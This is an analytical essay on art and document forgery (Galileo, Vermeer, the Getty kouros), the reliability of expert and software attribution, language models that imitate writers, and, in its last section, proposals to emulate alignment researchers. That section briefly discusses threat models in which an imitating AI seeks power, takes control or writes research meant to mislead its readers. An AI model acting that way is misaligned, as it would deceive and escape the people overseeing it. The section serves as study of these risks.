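The specialists who examined the drawings, printing, paper, ink and binding knew one another's conclusions and used them to explain whatever looked wrong in their own part of the work. As a result, their checks were not independent, even though a mistake about Galileo's brushwork has no obvious connection with a mistake about paper fibres. When Needham saw the unfamiliar watermark, he already knew that Bredekamp had argued that the drawings were Galileo's, and he decided that the book was a proof copy, which would explain the strange paper. Because the team believed the printing was genuine, sampling the paper seemed unnecessary. When Wilding challenged the attribution in June 2012, Bredekamp objected that he had been guaranteed that the paper and binding were authentic.

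The proof-copy theory did particular harm because it could explain so many anomalies. Unusual paper and unique misprints normally count against a book's authenticity. But if the book is a proof, nobody has another to compare it with, and each oddity can be taken as a sign of how early it is. Bredius had explained away the oddities of the "Emmaus" in a similar way.

The team members do not quite agree about what went wrong. In their introduction, they say they tried to rule out forgery instead of looking for confirmation. But Anonymous Swiss Collector's *A Galileo Forgery, edited by Horst Bredekamp et al* (2016), a review of the retraction, reports that the editors saw the fatal flaw as assuming the book was real and then looking for evidence of authenticity. The second account fits the decision about the fibres much better.

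Needham is the hardest on himself, and calls his own part "unconscious collaboration in forgery". He writes that an unfamiliar paper should have made him think of forgery at once, but he suspects that he never seriously considered it. Years earlier, he had even realized that he could use the damaged *L* to test whether the book was genuine. When he saw three undamaged letters in low-resolution pictures, he supposed that heavy ink had covered the damage, and then forgot to check the original. He had also admitted in *Galileo's O* that he could not convincingly explain one of the diagrams of Jupiter's moons. He now thinks this should have been enough to make him uneasy.

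Bredekamp puts more weight on the forger's skill. He sees the book as a duel with the whole community of specialists and marvels at details that the forger could not have expected anyone to notice. Wilding (2014), reviewing *A Galileo Forgery*, thinks this protects Bredekamp's reputation by exaggerating the quality of the fake. He estimates that a decent printer could make something similar for a few thousand dollars. Needham also doubts that the forgery was clever, since proof came only three weeks after the first serious doubt. The book's paper was convincing, though. In October 2012 outside specialists were still arguing about it, even after seeing the evidence from the printing.

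If De Caro's version is true, the specialists' contribution was even larger. He told PBS that he had wanted to make an ordinary copy, but his etchings looked too modern, so he had an accomplice paint the moons instead, using a wine glass to draw the circle. He planned to say that an eighteenth-century owner had filled in the blanks. He added Galileo's signature only after learning that his accomplice could imitate handwriting. By this account, he never planned a proof copy, and the scholars thought of it themselves. But De Caro also claims that he left all the mistakes in the book on purpose, as clues for the experts, which a forger would have reason to say even if it were false. According to the retraction, parts of an earlier account he gave to *The New Yorker* contradicted the physical evidence.

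Wilding's main criticism is that the team was built around Bredekamp, who had already published his conclusion, and paid too little attention to outsiders, including dealers and collectors. Gingerich had published his objections in 2009, two years before *Galileo's O* came out. Mowery had identified forged Galileos made with the same kind of plate in 2006, two years before the New York copy went to Berlin.

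## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Hofstede de Groot and Bredekamp each accepted a forgery as genuine, though Hofstede de Groot trusted his own eye over laboratory evidence and Bredekamp had help from a laboratory and a team of specialists. The table compares their cases with six others.

| Case | What experts accepted | What the forger had matched | Check that failed | First doubt | What settled it |
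|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Frans Hals" cavalier | Hals's brushwork | Brushwork, resistance to alcohol | The eye, alcohol test | Chemists' tests | Modern pigments, nails under the paint |
| *Supper at Emmaus* | An unknown side of Vermeer | Motifs, old canvas, hard paint | The eye, tests of the day | Two dealers' men, by eye | Confession, resin, later lead dating |
| Ireland's Shakespeare papers | A pious, affectionate Shakespeare | Old parchment, signature, seal | Literary taste, age of the paper | Readers of the published papers | Official registers, genuine signatures, confession |
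| Wise's pamphlets | Real poems in an unknown edition | The text | Wise's own bibliographies | No copies with early owners | Wood pulp, later typeface |
| Hitler diaries | Handwriting, sheer quantity | Handwriting, published dates | Comparison with forged samples | A former general's memory | Post-war materials, copied errors |
| Beltracchi's Campendonk | Motifs and symbols | A lost title, old canvas | The eye, comparison of labels | Titanium white | False labels, family inquiries, confession |
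| False Morrisseaus | Bright colours, black lines | Style, paint, canvas | The eye | The artist's objections | Letters under the paint, guilty pleas |
| Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius* | Drawings, early printing | Type, ink, old binding | X-ray fluorescence | An astronomer's objections | An undamaged letter, cotton fibres |

An expert's sense of style did not settle any of these cases by itself. In five of them the decisive evidence included a material too new for the work's supposed date, and titanium white played a part in a sixth. The exceptions are Ireland's papers and the Morrisseaus, whose forgers could use materials of the right age.

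Material tests failed too, either because the forger had prepared for them, as with the Hals and the *Emmaus*, or because they measured the wrong thing, as with the Galileo.

In at least six of the eight cases, the supposed source was a person or family that buyers could not question. Ireland cited a "Mr H.", Kujau cited a brother in the East German army, and the sellers of the *Emmaus* cited an unnamed Dutch family. Owners of genuine works often want privacy too, so a missing name is only modest evidence of forgery.

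Several people recognised a fraud by eye, among them Fowles and Lowengard with the *Emmaus*, Rendell with the Hitler diaries and the audience at *Vortigern*. Rendell and the audience had plenty of genuine work for comparison. Distance from the object and its owner may also have helped. Malone worked from printed facsimiles, while Warton and Parr heard the profession of faith from its proud owner, and Trevor-Roper was most impressed when he had the diaries piled up in front of him.

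### What an expert's approval is worth

A short calculation with invented figures shows why a good expert's approval can be such weak evidence that a work is genuine. Suppose 5 percent of new finds are genuine and the rest are skilled forgeries. An expert approves 90 percent of the genuine works but also 60 percent of the forgeries. A material test passes 98 percent of the genuine works and 10 percent of the forgeries.

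The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that a work is genuine divided by the chance that it is forged. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of genuine works that pass ÷ share of forgeries that pass)

The odds start at 5 to 95, or 0.053. The expert's approval multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, which gives 0.079, or a chance of about 7 percent. Passing the material test multiplies them by 0.98 ÷ 0.10 = 9.8, which gives 0.77, or about 44 percent. The same result in numbers of works, starting with a thousand finds:

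| Stage | Genuine | Forged | Chance that a work is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finds | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Approved by the expert | 45 | 570 | 7% |
| Also passed the material test | 44 | 57 | 44% |

This expert approves nearly all genuine works but also most forgeries, so his approval is weak evidence. His rejection is much stronger evidence because he rejects 380 forgeries and only 5 genuine works, so a rejected work has about a 1 percent chance of being genuine. If Duveen's men and Bredius had both been as skilled as this expert, a buyer should have given more weight to the rejection in the cable than to the approval in the article. Failing the material test is also stronger evidence than passing it. An approved work that passes is still slightly more likely to be forged than genuine, while one that fails has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being genuine.

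The starting figure of 5 percent is plausible. Kallir (2026), in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?*, writes that her institute receives more than 100 supposed works by the Austrian painter Egon Schiele each year, and that about 95 percent are fakes, forgeries or misattributions. But she and her staff can easily spot most of these, unlike the skilled forgeries in the example. Once the staff have removed the obvious ones, a larger share of the remaining works must be genuine.

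The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who thinks half of all finds are genuine would be 94 percent sure of one that passed the same two checks. Scholars who already believed Vermeer had painted more religious pictures were in roughly this position when the *Emmaus* appeared.

The multiplication also assumes that a forger who fools the expert is no more likely than other forgers to pass the material test. Kujau fits this assumption, but Van Meegeren doesn't, because he took great care over both style and materials. If 30 percent of the forgeries that fooled the expert also passed the material test, the final chance would be about 20 percent instead of 44.

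Now suppose the owner asks a second expert instead of a laboratory. He has probably read the same books as the first expert and looks at the same features, so he will probably approve the same forgeries. If he approves 98 percent of the genuine works and 95 percent of the forgeries that the first expert approved, his approval raises the chance that the work is genuine only from 7.3 to 7.5 percent, even if he is just as good as the first expert and the two have never spoken. If their mistakes were unrelated, his approval would multiply the odds by another 1.5 and raise the chance to about 11 percent.

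### The Getty kouros

The calculation assumes that laboratory tests are better than judgment by eye at telling a forgery from a genuine work, but the Getty kouros shows that this is not always true. A kouros is an ancient Greek statue of a standing nude youth. The J. Paul Getty Museum in California received this one on approval in September 1983, in seven pieces. Brodie (2012), in *Getty Kouros*, reports that more than thirty experts inspected it, and that the museum agreed in January 1985 to buy it for $9.5 million despite reservations about its proportions and style.

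A surface test had helped persuade the museum. The statue is made of dolomite, a marble that contains magnesium, and the magnesium seemed to have leached out of the surface. Scientists believed this could happen only naturally, over centuries.

Some connoisseurs still had doubts. The archaeologist Evelyn Harrison first saw the statue in January 1985, when it was lying unglued in the basement. In the J. Paul Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993), she recalls that it somehow looked new and criticises its doughy curls and lifeless collarbones. In the same volume, the Getty's curator Marion True explains that the hair most resembles that of kouroi from around 600 BC, while the feet resemble those of statues made at least 50 years later.

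Later findings undermined the evidence that had reassured the museum. Further analysis showed that the surface layer was mostly calcium oxalate. Lichens can produce this over time, but so can oxalic acid, which forgers use to clean stone. Researchers also found that they could remove magnesium from dolomite artificially. The letters that traced the statue to a Swiss collection turned out to be forged. One was dated 1952 but had a postal code introduced in 1972.

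The connoisseurs' doubts therefore held up better than the first test. But neither the doubts nor the forged letters prove that the statue is modern. A dealer might forge a history for a genuine statue to hide an illegal excavation.

In 1990 the museum bought a fake torso that resembled the kouros and tried, without success, to prove its own statue false. The two came from different blocks, and the torso had marks from power tools that the kouros lacked. Peter Rockwell, a marble carver, thought a modern carver would need radical retraining to reproduce the tool marks in the hair. Conservators tried more than 200 ways of imitating the surface, and none matched it. But they dropped any recipe that was too expensive or took too long, and a forger hoping for millions of dollars might have been willing to spend more money and time.

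Radiocarbon dating did not help establish whether the surface layer was old. It gave the layer an age of several thousand years, but the scientists got similar ages from layers they had made themselves with acid.

The Oxford archaeologist John Boardman tested his own judgment by looking through pictures of authentic kouroi and asking how he would react to each if it appeared on the market without documents. He found that he would have rejected several. If connoisseurs would reject many genuine kouroi, their rejection of the Getty kouros is weaker evidence than it seems. Boardman also suspected that, when he first saw the statue, he had been too easily persuaded by scientific arguments he couldn't adequately judge. The specialists who examined the Galileo had influenced one another in much the same way.

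The Getty took the kouros to Athens in May 1992, where nineteen experts met and disagreed about it. According to The Art Newspaper, none of the Greek scholars present thought it genuine. For decades its label gave the date as about 530 BC "or modern forgery". *The Getty kouros* (2018), a Looting Matters blog post that quotes the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the museum left the statue out of its newly installed galleries and put it in storage. Its authenticity is still unresolved.

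### The forgeries nobody has counted

The table includes only forgeries that have been exposed. It omits those that experts still accept as genuine, and also the crude ones that Kallir's staff reject every week, which are rarely written about. It therefore cannot show how often experts are right.

This set of cases probably also makes material tests look more effective than they are. Laboratories exposed many of the forgers in it, so a forger who used only old materials is less likely to be included.

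In *Art Forgery Detection using Kolmogorov Arnold and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Boccuzzo, Meyer and Schaerf tried to find some of Beltracchi's unidentified forgeries. They assumed that there were more than 250 and that some might be among the accepted works of the painters he imitated. They trained a program to recognise the forger, whereas other researchers usually train one to recognise a painter. They used 53 of his works, including forgeries, open imitations and his own compositions, and 1,281 pictures attributed to eleven artists he had forged. In each of ten runs, with different pictures held back for testing, the program classified parts of 13 to 21 supposedly genuine paintings as Beltracchi's.

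These are only leads. The researchers examined three pictures attributed to André Derain and noted that his loose brushwork was rare in their collection, so the program may have reacted to the brushwork rather than to signs of Beltracchi's hand. The labels were also unreliable. Most of the images came from a public website, and one of the suspicious "Klimts" is titled *Ode to Klimt*, which suggests that it is another artist's tribute.

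### Software that judges style

Most attribution programs work from photographs. Developers collect photographs of pictures by the artist and by imitators, pupils or similar painters, cut them into small squares, and adjust the program until it can separate the two groups. The program then scores a new picture by which group it resembles more. Its score isn't affected by concern for reputation or the hope of owning a masterpiece, two causes of error that affected Bredius and *Stern*. But the program may share other errors with human experts, which would make it a less independent check.

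*The Lute Player* exists in three closely related versions. Scholars agree that Caravaggio painted the one in the Hermitage in St Petersburg. They have disagreed about the version in the Wildenstein collection, and most considered the one from Badminton House in England a copy. Hyperallergic's *AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts* reports that Sotheby's sold the Badminton picture in 2001 for £71,000, suggesting that it was by Carlo Magnone, a minor seventeenth-century painter. Keith Christiansen of the Metropolitan Museum wrote to one of the painting's owners in 2007 that no modern scholar would ever entertain the idea that Caravaggio painted it.

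In September 2025 the Swiss company Art Recognition announced a score of 85.7 percent in favour of the Badminton picture and 38 percent for the Wildenstein version, which Christiansen had championed. Christiansen disputed both conclusions, and Sotheby's stood by its attribution.

Art Recognition replies in *Caravaggio's Lute Player* that its program acts as a "tie breaker" between experts who can't agree, and that the result matches the archival and technical arguments of the art historian Clovis Whitfield. Two methods that reach the same conclusion are better evidence than one, but Whitfield had bought the picture in 2001, so he was hardly neutral. A faithful copy of a Caravaggio will also resemble the original in many of the ways that a photograph records.

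A score of 85.7 percent expresses how strongly the program associates an image with the pictures labelled "Caravaggio", not the probability that Caravaggio painted it, as the art historian Kiersten Thamm explains in Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can't tell you*. Carina Popovici, who runs Art Recognition, has said that anything over 80 percent is very high. But if a program were right about 85 percent of genuine works and 85 percent of false ones, a positive result would raise the invented starting chance of 5 percent to only about 23 percent.

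Two programs disagreed about whether Raphael painted the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child. In early 2023 researchers at the University of Bradford used face recognition to compare it with Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. They found a resemblance of 95 percent and concluded that the same artist had painted both. Art Recognition's program then gave an 85 percent probability that Raphael had not painted the Tondo.

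The disagreement arose because engineers design face recognition to identify the same face in different photographs, ignoring differences of lighting and angle. Popovici, in *Two A.I. Models Produced Different Results When Authenticating a Raphael Painting*, argues that it would also find a high similarity between pictures of the same face by different painters. A Raphael specialist told The Art Newspaper that the Tondo was clearly a nineteenth-century copy, and that its features matched because somebody had copied them. Hassan Ugail, who led the Bradford work, conceded to Popovici that his group had not tried the method on known copies or on Madonnas by other artists. Without that comparison, the researchers lacked the calculation's figure for how many forgeries would pass, so nobody could tell how strongly a 95 percent resemblance supported an attribution to Raphael.

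Ugail's group then built a second program that examines how a picture is painted, and he announced that it too indicated the Tondo was most likely a Raphael. Art Recognition objected that the group had trained it on only 49 Raphaels and had included no imitation Madonnas among the contrasting pictures. The company says it used more than 100 images and plenty of imitations, and it has published its Raphael dataset, so others can check that claim. The objection about imitations seems right to me, because training a program only to distinguish Raphael from other named painters doesn't train it to distinguish him from an imitator, as the Tondo requires.

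Popovici's own advice also gives reason to doubt the Caravaggio score. She recommends at least 100 images of authentic works in most cases and calls a smaller set a red flag, but only a few dozen paintings by Caravaggio survive, and even fewer by Van Eyck. In *AI on Van Eyck*, Busiakiewicz (2026) reports that the company has since given negative scores of 91 and 86 percent to two pictures long associated with Van Eyck, in Philadelphia and Turin.

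Programs have also given conflicting results for Rubens. In 2021 Art Recognition announced 91 percent certainty that he had not painted *Samson and Delilah*, in the National Gallery in London. *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result by a narrow margin. Its program gave the picture a score of 0.65, and the threshold for a Rubens was 0.61. But the program rejected *Head of a Young Man*, which scholars accept as a Rubens. It was right about 85 percent of the time on a test of only 14 paintings, so one more mistake would have lowered that figure by seven points.

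Afifi and colleagues averaged the results of five neural networks and likened this to consulting several independent experts. But all five networks had learned from the same paintings, so they are more like the second expert in the calculation, who has read the same books as the first.

The strongest evidence for the software comes from tests on Beltracchi's forgeries. Popovici told Holland, in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*, that her company had tested many of his paintings and that the programs rated every one as fake with high probability. Experts had approved many of these paintings, so this is a real success if the programs had not been trained on them. Its value also depends on how often the same programs reject genuine works.

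Software that analyzes style is only partly independent of connoisseurs, because it is trained on pictures that scholars have already accepted. It may detect small regularities that a forger painting for human eyes never thought to copy. But in 1944 the accepted Vermeers included six biblical paintings by Van Meegeren, and a program trained on them would probably have classified another of his forgeries as genuine.

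Researchers can make the check more independent by measuring something other than a photograph. *When The Art Connoisseur Is a Robot* (Liu, 2022) describes an experiment in which four art students each painted three similar pictures of a water lily with identical materials. A program that used only the relief of the paint surface attributed 96 percent of 720 small patches to the right student. The students were not trying to imitate one another, so the experiment did not test the method against forgery.

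The art market has already begun to use the scores. In late 2024 a Swiss auction house sold a watercolour for 15,000 francs as the work of Marianne von Werefkin, relying on Art Recognition's research. Popovici said there was little other evidence for the attribution. If scholars accept the watercolour as hers, developers may use it to train the next program.

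## Language models that copy a writer's or artist's style

The programs that attribute paintings are trained to recognise a style, but developers also train models to produce one. Studies of the results measure preference (which of two works people like better), resemblance (how close a work comes to the style of the person imitated) and competence (whether the imitator can do what that person can do, such as answer a question correctly). A forged Vermeer succeeds if people admire it and take it for a Vermeer, but people often want a language model to be competent as well.

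### Fifty authors and 28 graduate writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, with imitations by 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes. For each author, the researchers prepared a detailed description of what happens in a real passage. Three of the writers each wrote a new version of up to 450 words from that description, using 20 sample passages and notes on the author's style. They earned $75 per piece and had no deadline.

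The researchers gave three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same instructions and samples. For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn each description back into the author's words. They left the test passage out of the training data.

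The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of versions, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writers judged their own work. For some pairs the readers chose the better-written version, and for others they also saw the original passage and chose the version closer to its style. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI version. The figures for prompting were calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

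| Readers | How the model was used | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate writers | Prompted with samples | 29% | 27% |
| Graduate writers | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Prompted with samples | 51% | 57% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic. Among the graduate writers, the ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16 for style and from 0.13 to 1.87 for quality. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the person. If readers choose the AI with probability p, these odds are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, so the ratio is the square of p/(1 − p). The square root of 8.16 is about 2.86, so the graduate writers chose the AI almost three times as often as the person when judging style. Their preference on quality was much weaker. They chose the AI about 52 to 63 percent of the time, allowing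 for the margin of error.

The fine-tuned model won more than half the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. An editor's trained ear and Pangram would therefore have failed on the same texts.

### What the comparison leaves out

In one published experiment, graduate students compared AI imitations of authors with imitations by other students, not with the authors' own writing. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* wrongly describes them as preferring the AI imitations to the authors' own writing, or being unable to tell the two apart. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyse the same experiment with a smaller panel of general readers. They explain that the originals were left out because readers might have recognised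 them or found them online. That is a sensible reason, but the experiment therefore showed only that the model was a better mimic than a talented graduate student.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published, while the students had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered. GPT-4o then corrected the fine-tuned model's grammar and logical inconsistencies before anyone judged the text. The model produced only one excerpt per author, so thousands of judgments rest on 30 AI texts.

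Both sides also worked from a supplied description of the story. Turning that into good prose takes skill, but a novelist also has to invent the events and keep hundreds of pages consistent. According to the paper, models of the time could not do that by themselves over thousands of words. In University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), co-author Paramveer Dhillon says he is fairly confident that the imitation of voice will carry over to longer works, but calls plot, pacing and character a bigger challenge.

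Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the graduate writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Their fee would buy a finished novel, though, whereas somebody would still have to plan, steer and edit the model's raw text. Even so, imitating a style now takes far less work than the years Van Meegeren put into the *Emmaus*.

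Dhillon says the model still struggled to match the style of the author Tony Tulathimutte. He suggests that two books gave it too little to learn from, but the paper found almost no relation between the amount of training text and the model's success. His other explanation, that Tulathimutte's internet slang and abrupt changes of tone are hard to reproduce, seems more likely.

Readers can also prefer the version that resembles the author less. Chakrabarty and Dhillon quote a general reader who complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace was known for long sentences. General readers mostly preferred clear, flowing prose. The graduate writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice and to particular images, but after learning which excerpts AI had written, one admitted looking mainly for readability.

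### A model of Daniel Dennett

An earlier experiment did compare a model with the person it imitated. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without selecting the best. Participants had to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

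The 25 experts on Dennett chose correctly 51 percent of the time. The researchers had expected 80 percent, and guessing would have yielded 20 percent. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, none of the experts got all ten questions right, and they had the most trouble with the one about whether people could build a robot with beliefs and desires. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

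The experts could often recognise Dennett's answer, even though every question came with four answers from the model. But *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that on two of the ten questions, experts picked one of the model's answers more often than his. Their task was to say who had written an answer, so one that convinced them could still be bad philosophy or a view that Dennett would reject.

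### Artists judge copies of their own work

For *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve living artists to grade ChatGPT's imitations of their work. Each artist supplied images of three works, and ChatGPT made two pastiches of each, 72 in all. On a scale of 1 to 10, the artists gave an average of 3.58 for how far they recognised their own style and 4.83 for artistic value, though the grades varied widely from artist to artist.

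The Romanian artist Ion Grigorescu painted *Măriuca* to convey an idea and an emotion, and did not want it to look complete. ChatGPT's pastiche filled the picture with detail, and he thought only the bed cover had the right spirit. Tom Chamberlain builds up his drawings by drawing, erasing and redrawing marks until the surface looks almost weightless. He called the pastiches a kind of paraphrase and wanted "more hand, more touch".

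Grigorescu knew what he had deliberately left out, and Chamberlain knew how his surface had come about. An outside judge would have had to guess these things from the pictures. The head that Van Meegeren copied from the *Girl with a Pearl Earring* had a similar fault, which only X-rays revealed. An artist presumably also remembers discarded and unexhibited work, and so has more works to compare than any critic does.

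But the artists knew that a machine had made the pictures, and some may have disliked being copied. They did not grade imitations by people, so it is unknown whether a gifted student would have scored higher than 3.58. A fairer test would hide who made each picture and mix the machine's pictures with human imitations and a few of the artist's own works that the artist barely remembers.

Dinu and colleagues also used five computer-vision models to compare the images. The pastiches were very close to the originals in colour and texture but much further away on measures that respond to composition and fine detail. The researchers treat this as a failure of imitation. However, the prompt given to ChatGPT called for a "different composition and concept", so a pastiche that followed the instructions should have differed in this way. The five models also measure distance on different scales, so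 it is hard to say how large the gap is.

The artists' low grades are consistent with the results for models fine-tuned on individual authors, because ChatGPT worked from a general prompt and was not trained on each artist's complete works. The graduate writers also mostly rejected the output of prompted models, the closest equivalent in the author experiment. The two studies therefore can't show whether the artists gave low grades because they knew their own work so well or because ChatGPT's imitations were worse. Researchers could test this by training a model on all of a living novelist's books and asking the novelist to judge its output without knowing the source.

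### Copies of ChatGPT

Novelists and painters are harder to test for competence than a model that imitates another model, because stories and paintings have no answer key. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made their own copies to check this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

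At first the copies looked impressive. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the copies' answers as equal or better. The copies also came very close to ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the model used a list 13 percent of the time before imitation training and 81 percent of the time after the most training. ChatGPT itself used a list again in 83 percent of its second answers to these prompts, so the copy had little room to improve.

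The researchers then tested the copies on questions with known answers. The next table gives the copies' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before imitation | After copying ChatGPT's general conversations | After copying its answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

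Training on ChatGPT's general conversations made the models sound more like ChatGPT but know less. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning method with the same kind of opening, list and summary as ChatGPT, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors. GPT-4 rated the copies much as the crowd workers did, so using it as the judge instead did not provide an independent check.

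Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model acquires most of its knowledge in its original training, and that a much smaller set of imitation data mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. But when they trained the larger model more narrowly, on about 6,000 examples of factual questions and answers, it closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Even in 2023, imitation could pass on some competence if the examples covered the task.

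### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

Since then, developers have trained smaller models on both the answers and the written-out reasoning of stronger ones, a method called distillation. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The distilled models averaged 90.0 percent accuracy on arithmetic, logic and other reasoning problems, against 85.7 percent for comparable models without distillation. The smallest distilled model improved from 50 to 81 percent on syllogisms. These gains contradict the claim that imitation teaches only style, although the distilled models' average was still well below DeepSeek-R1's 97.2 percent.

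*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that learning from a stronger model's reasoning (distillation) can work better than learning by trial and error from a model's own attempts. The distilled model also used words such as "wait" and "maybe" far more often. This may mean that it considered more alternatives, but it could also have copied the hesitations without reconsidering anything. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distilled models have distinctive internal features, and that researchers could use some of them to make the reasoning longer or more direct. This suggests that distillation changes more than a model's vocabulary.

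Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output, can produce empty imitation. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeat themselves and keep reconsidering until they fail to give an answer. Hu and colleagues compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for the students, compared with 0.53 for the models without distillation. The students had learned to write about as much as the teacher, but they were worse at matching the length to the problem.

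Hu and colleagues call this a collapse, which is too strong for models whose accuracy went up. People's reaction times are also a doubtful standard for a machine, especially since DeepSeek-R1 solved more of the problems than people did. But the finding matters to anyone who takes long, careful-looking reasoning as a sign that a model has recognised a hard problem, because the length of a distilled model's reasoning may reflect how its teacher wrote more than how hard the problem is.

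## What the forgeries show about emulated researchers

The small models that copied ChatGPT or DeepSeek-R1 could be graded against answer keys. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed imitating the work of a human researcher, which is harder to grade. AI may advance faster than people can study its risks, and many imitated alignment researchers might help safety work keep up.

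### The proposal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the simplest version in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. If the user is bad at the task, the copycat can imitate the user working with AI tools.

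Another version uses a model that only predicts text. Users give it the opening of an excellent piece of alignment research, such as the title page of a report from a respected group, and it predicts the rest. Supporters of this idea have pointed out that a model asked for exceptionally good research may predict what a powerful AI would write, perhaps one trying to mislead its readers. Similarly, an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from human players in 1990, but today it probably came from a computer.

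*Cognitive Emulation*, a 2023 proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, sets a higher standard than matching behaviour. The company wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It planned to copy the steps of human thought, but not the neurons, and to keep track of every part of the system that nobody understood. It hoped to use the emulations to speed up alignment research.

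Conjecture also distinguished two reasons for trusting a copy of a person. People might trust a simulated brain because they trust the copying process, even if they can't understand the result. Or they might trust a system because they can understand it directly. Neither reason applies to a language model fine-tuned on someone's papers. The training data contains what the person published, which is only part of what they thought, and nobody can yet fully trace how such a model reaches its conclusions.

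*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the strongest claim for the safety of imitation. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and an AI that took control and allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation, easy to tell from a person.

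Critics reply that good imitation may require an inner process that decides what to think about next, and that this process might seek power in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a process would only have seen its choices affect the computation it runs in. Its simplest theory of its own effects would therefore cover only that computation, so it would have no reason to act on the outside world. Comparing a system's output with a person's can't settle this dispute, which is about what happens inside a system whose output looks right.

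Their conclusion is also limited to extinction, and an emulation that wouldn't cause extinction could still be a poor researcher. People who delegate alignment work to an emulation need it to notice when an experiment doesn't test what it was meant to test, or when a reassuring result has a more ordinary explanation. They trust a human researcher to do this because of that person's record. The record is evidence about the emulation only if the emulation's work comes from the same judgment. An emulation that had only the researcher's style would make mistakes the researcher would have caught, and readers would already trust the style it wrote in.

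Christiano himself concluded that the copycat plan is seriously flawed, because machines can't match people exactly. He imagined a person who stacks some blocks in three seconds in 95 percent of trials and knocks them over in the other 5 percent. A robot can knock them over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them, which the person never takes. If the robot fails with probability q, the chance that it and the person do the same thing in a given trial is 0.05 × q, so the best imitation by this measure is a robot that always fails.

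An emulated researcher could go wrong in the same way. If it can't find a flaw the real researcher would have found, its closest match to that researcher's work may be the cautious paragraph they write after finding nothing.

### Research judgment in current models

Some recent automated researchers don't imitate anyone in particular. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method did not significantly improve a production model, though Anthropic tried only one method there. By August 2026, automated researchers had also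 found a way to reduce deception that worked on a larger model and beat the ideas of experienced researchers.

Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for weak research judgment, which would reduce the need to emulate researchers. But running more experiments helps only if something can separate the good ideas from the bad, and Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a clear score.

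Models do less well when they have to judge ideas without such a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers' preferences were clear and confident. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time. With so few pairs of proposals, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points.

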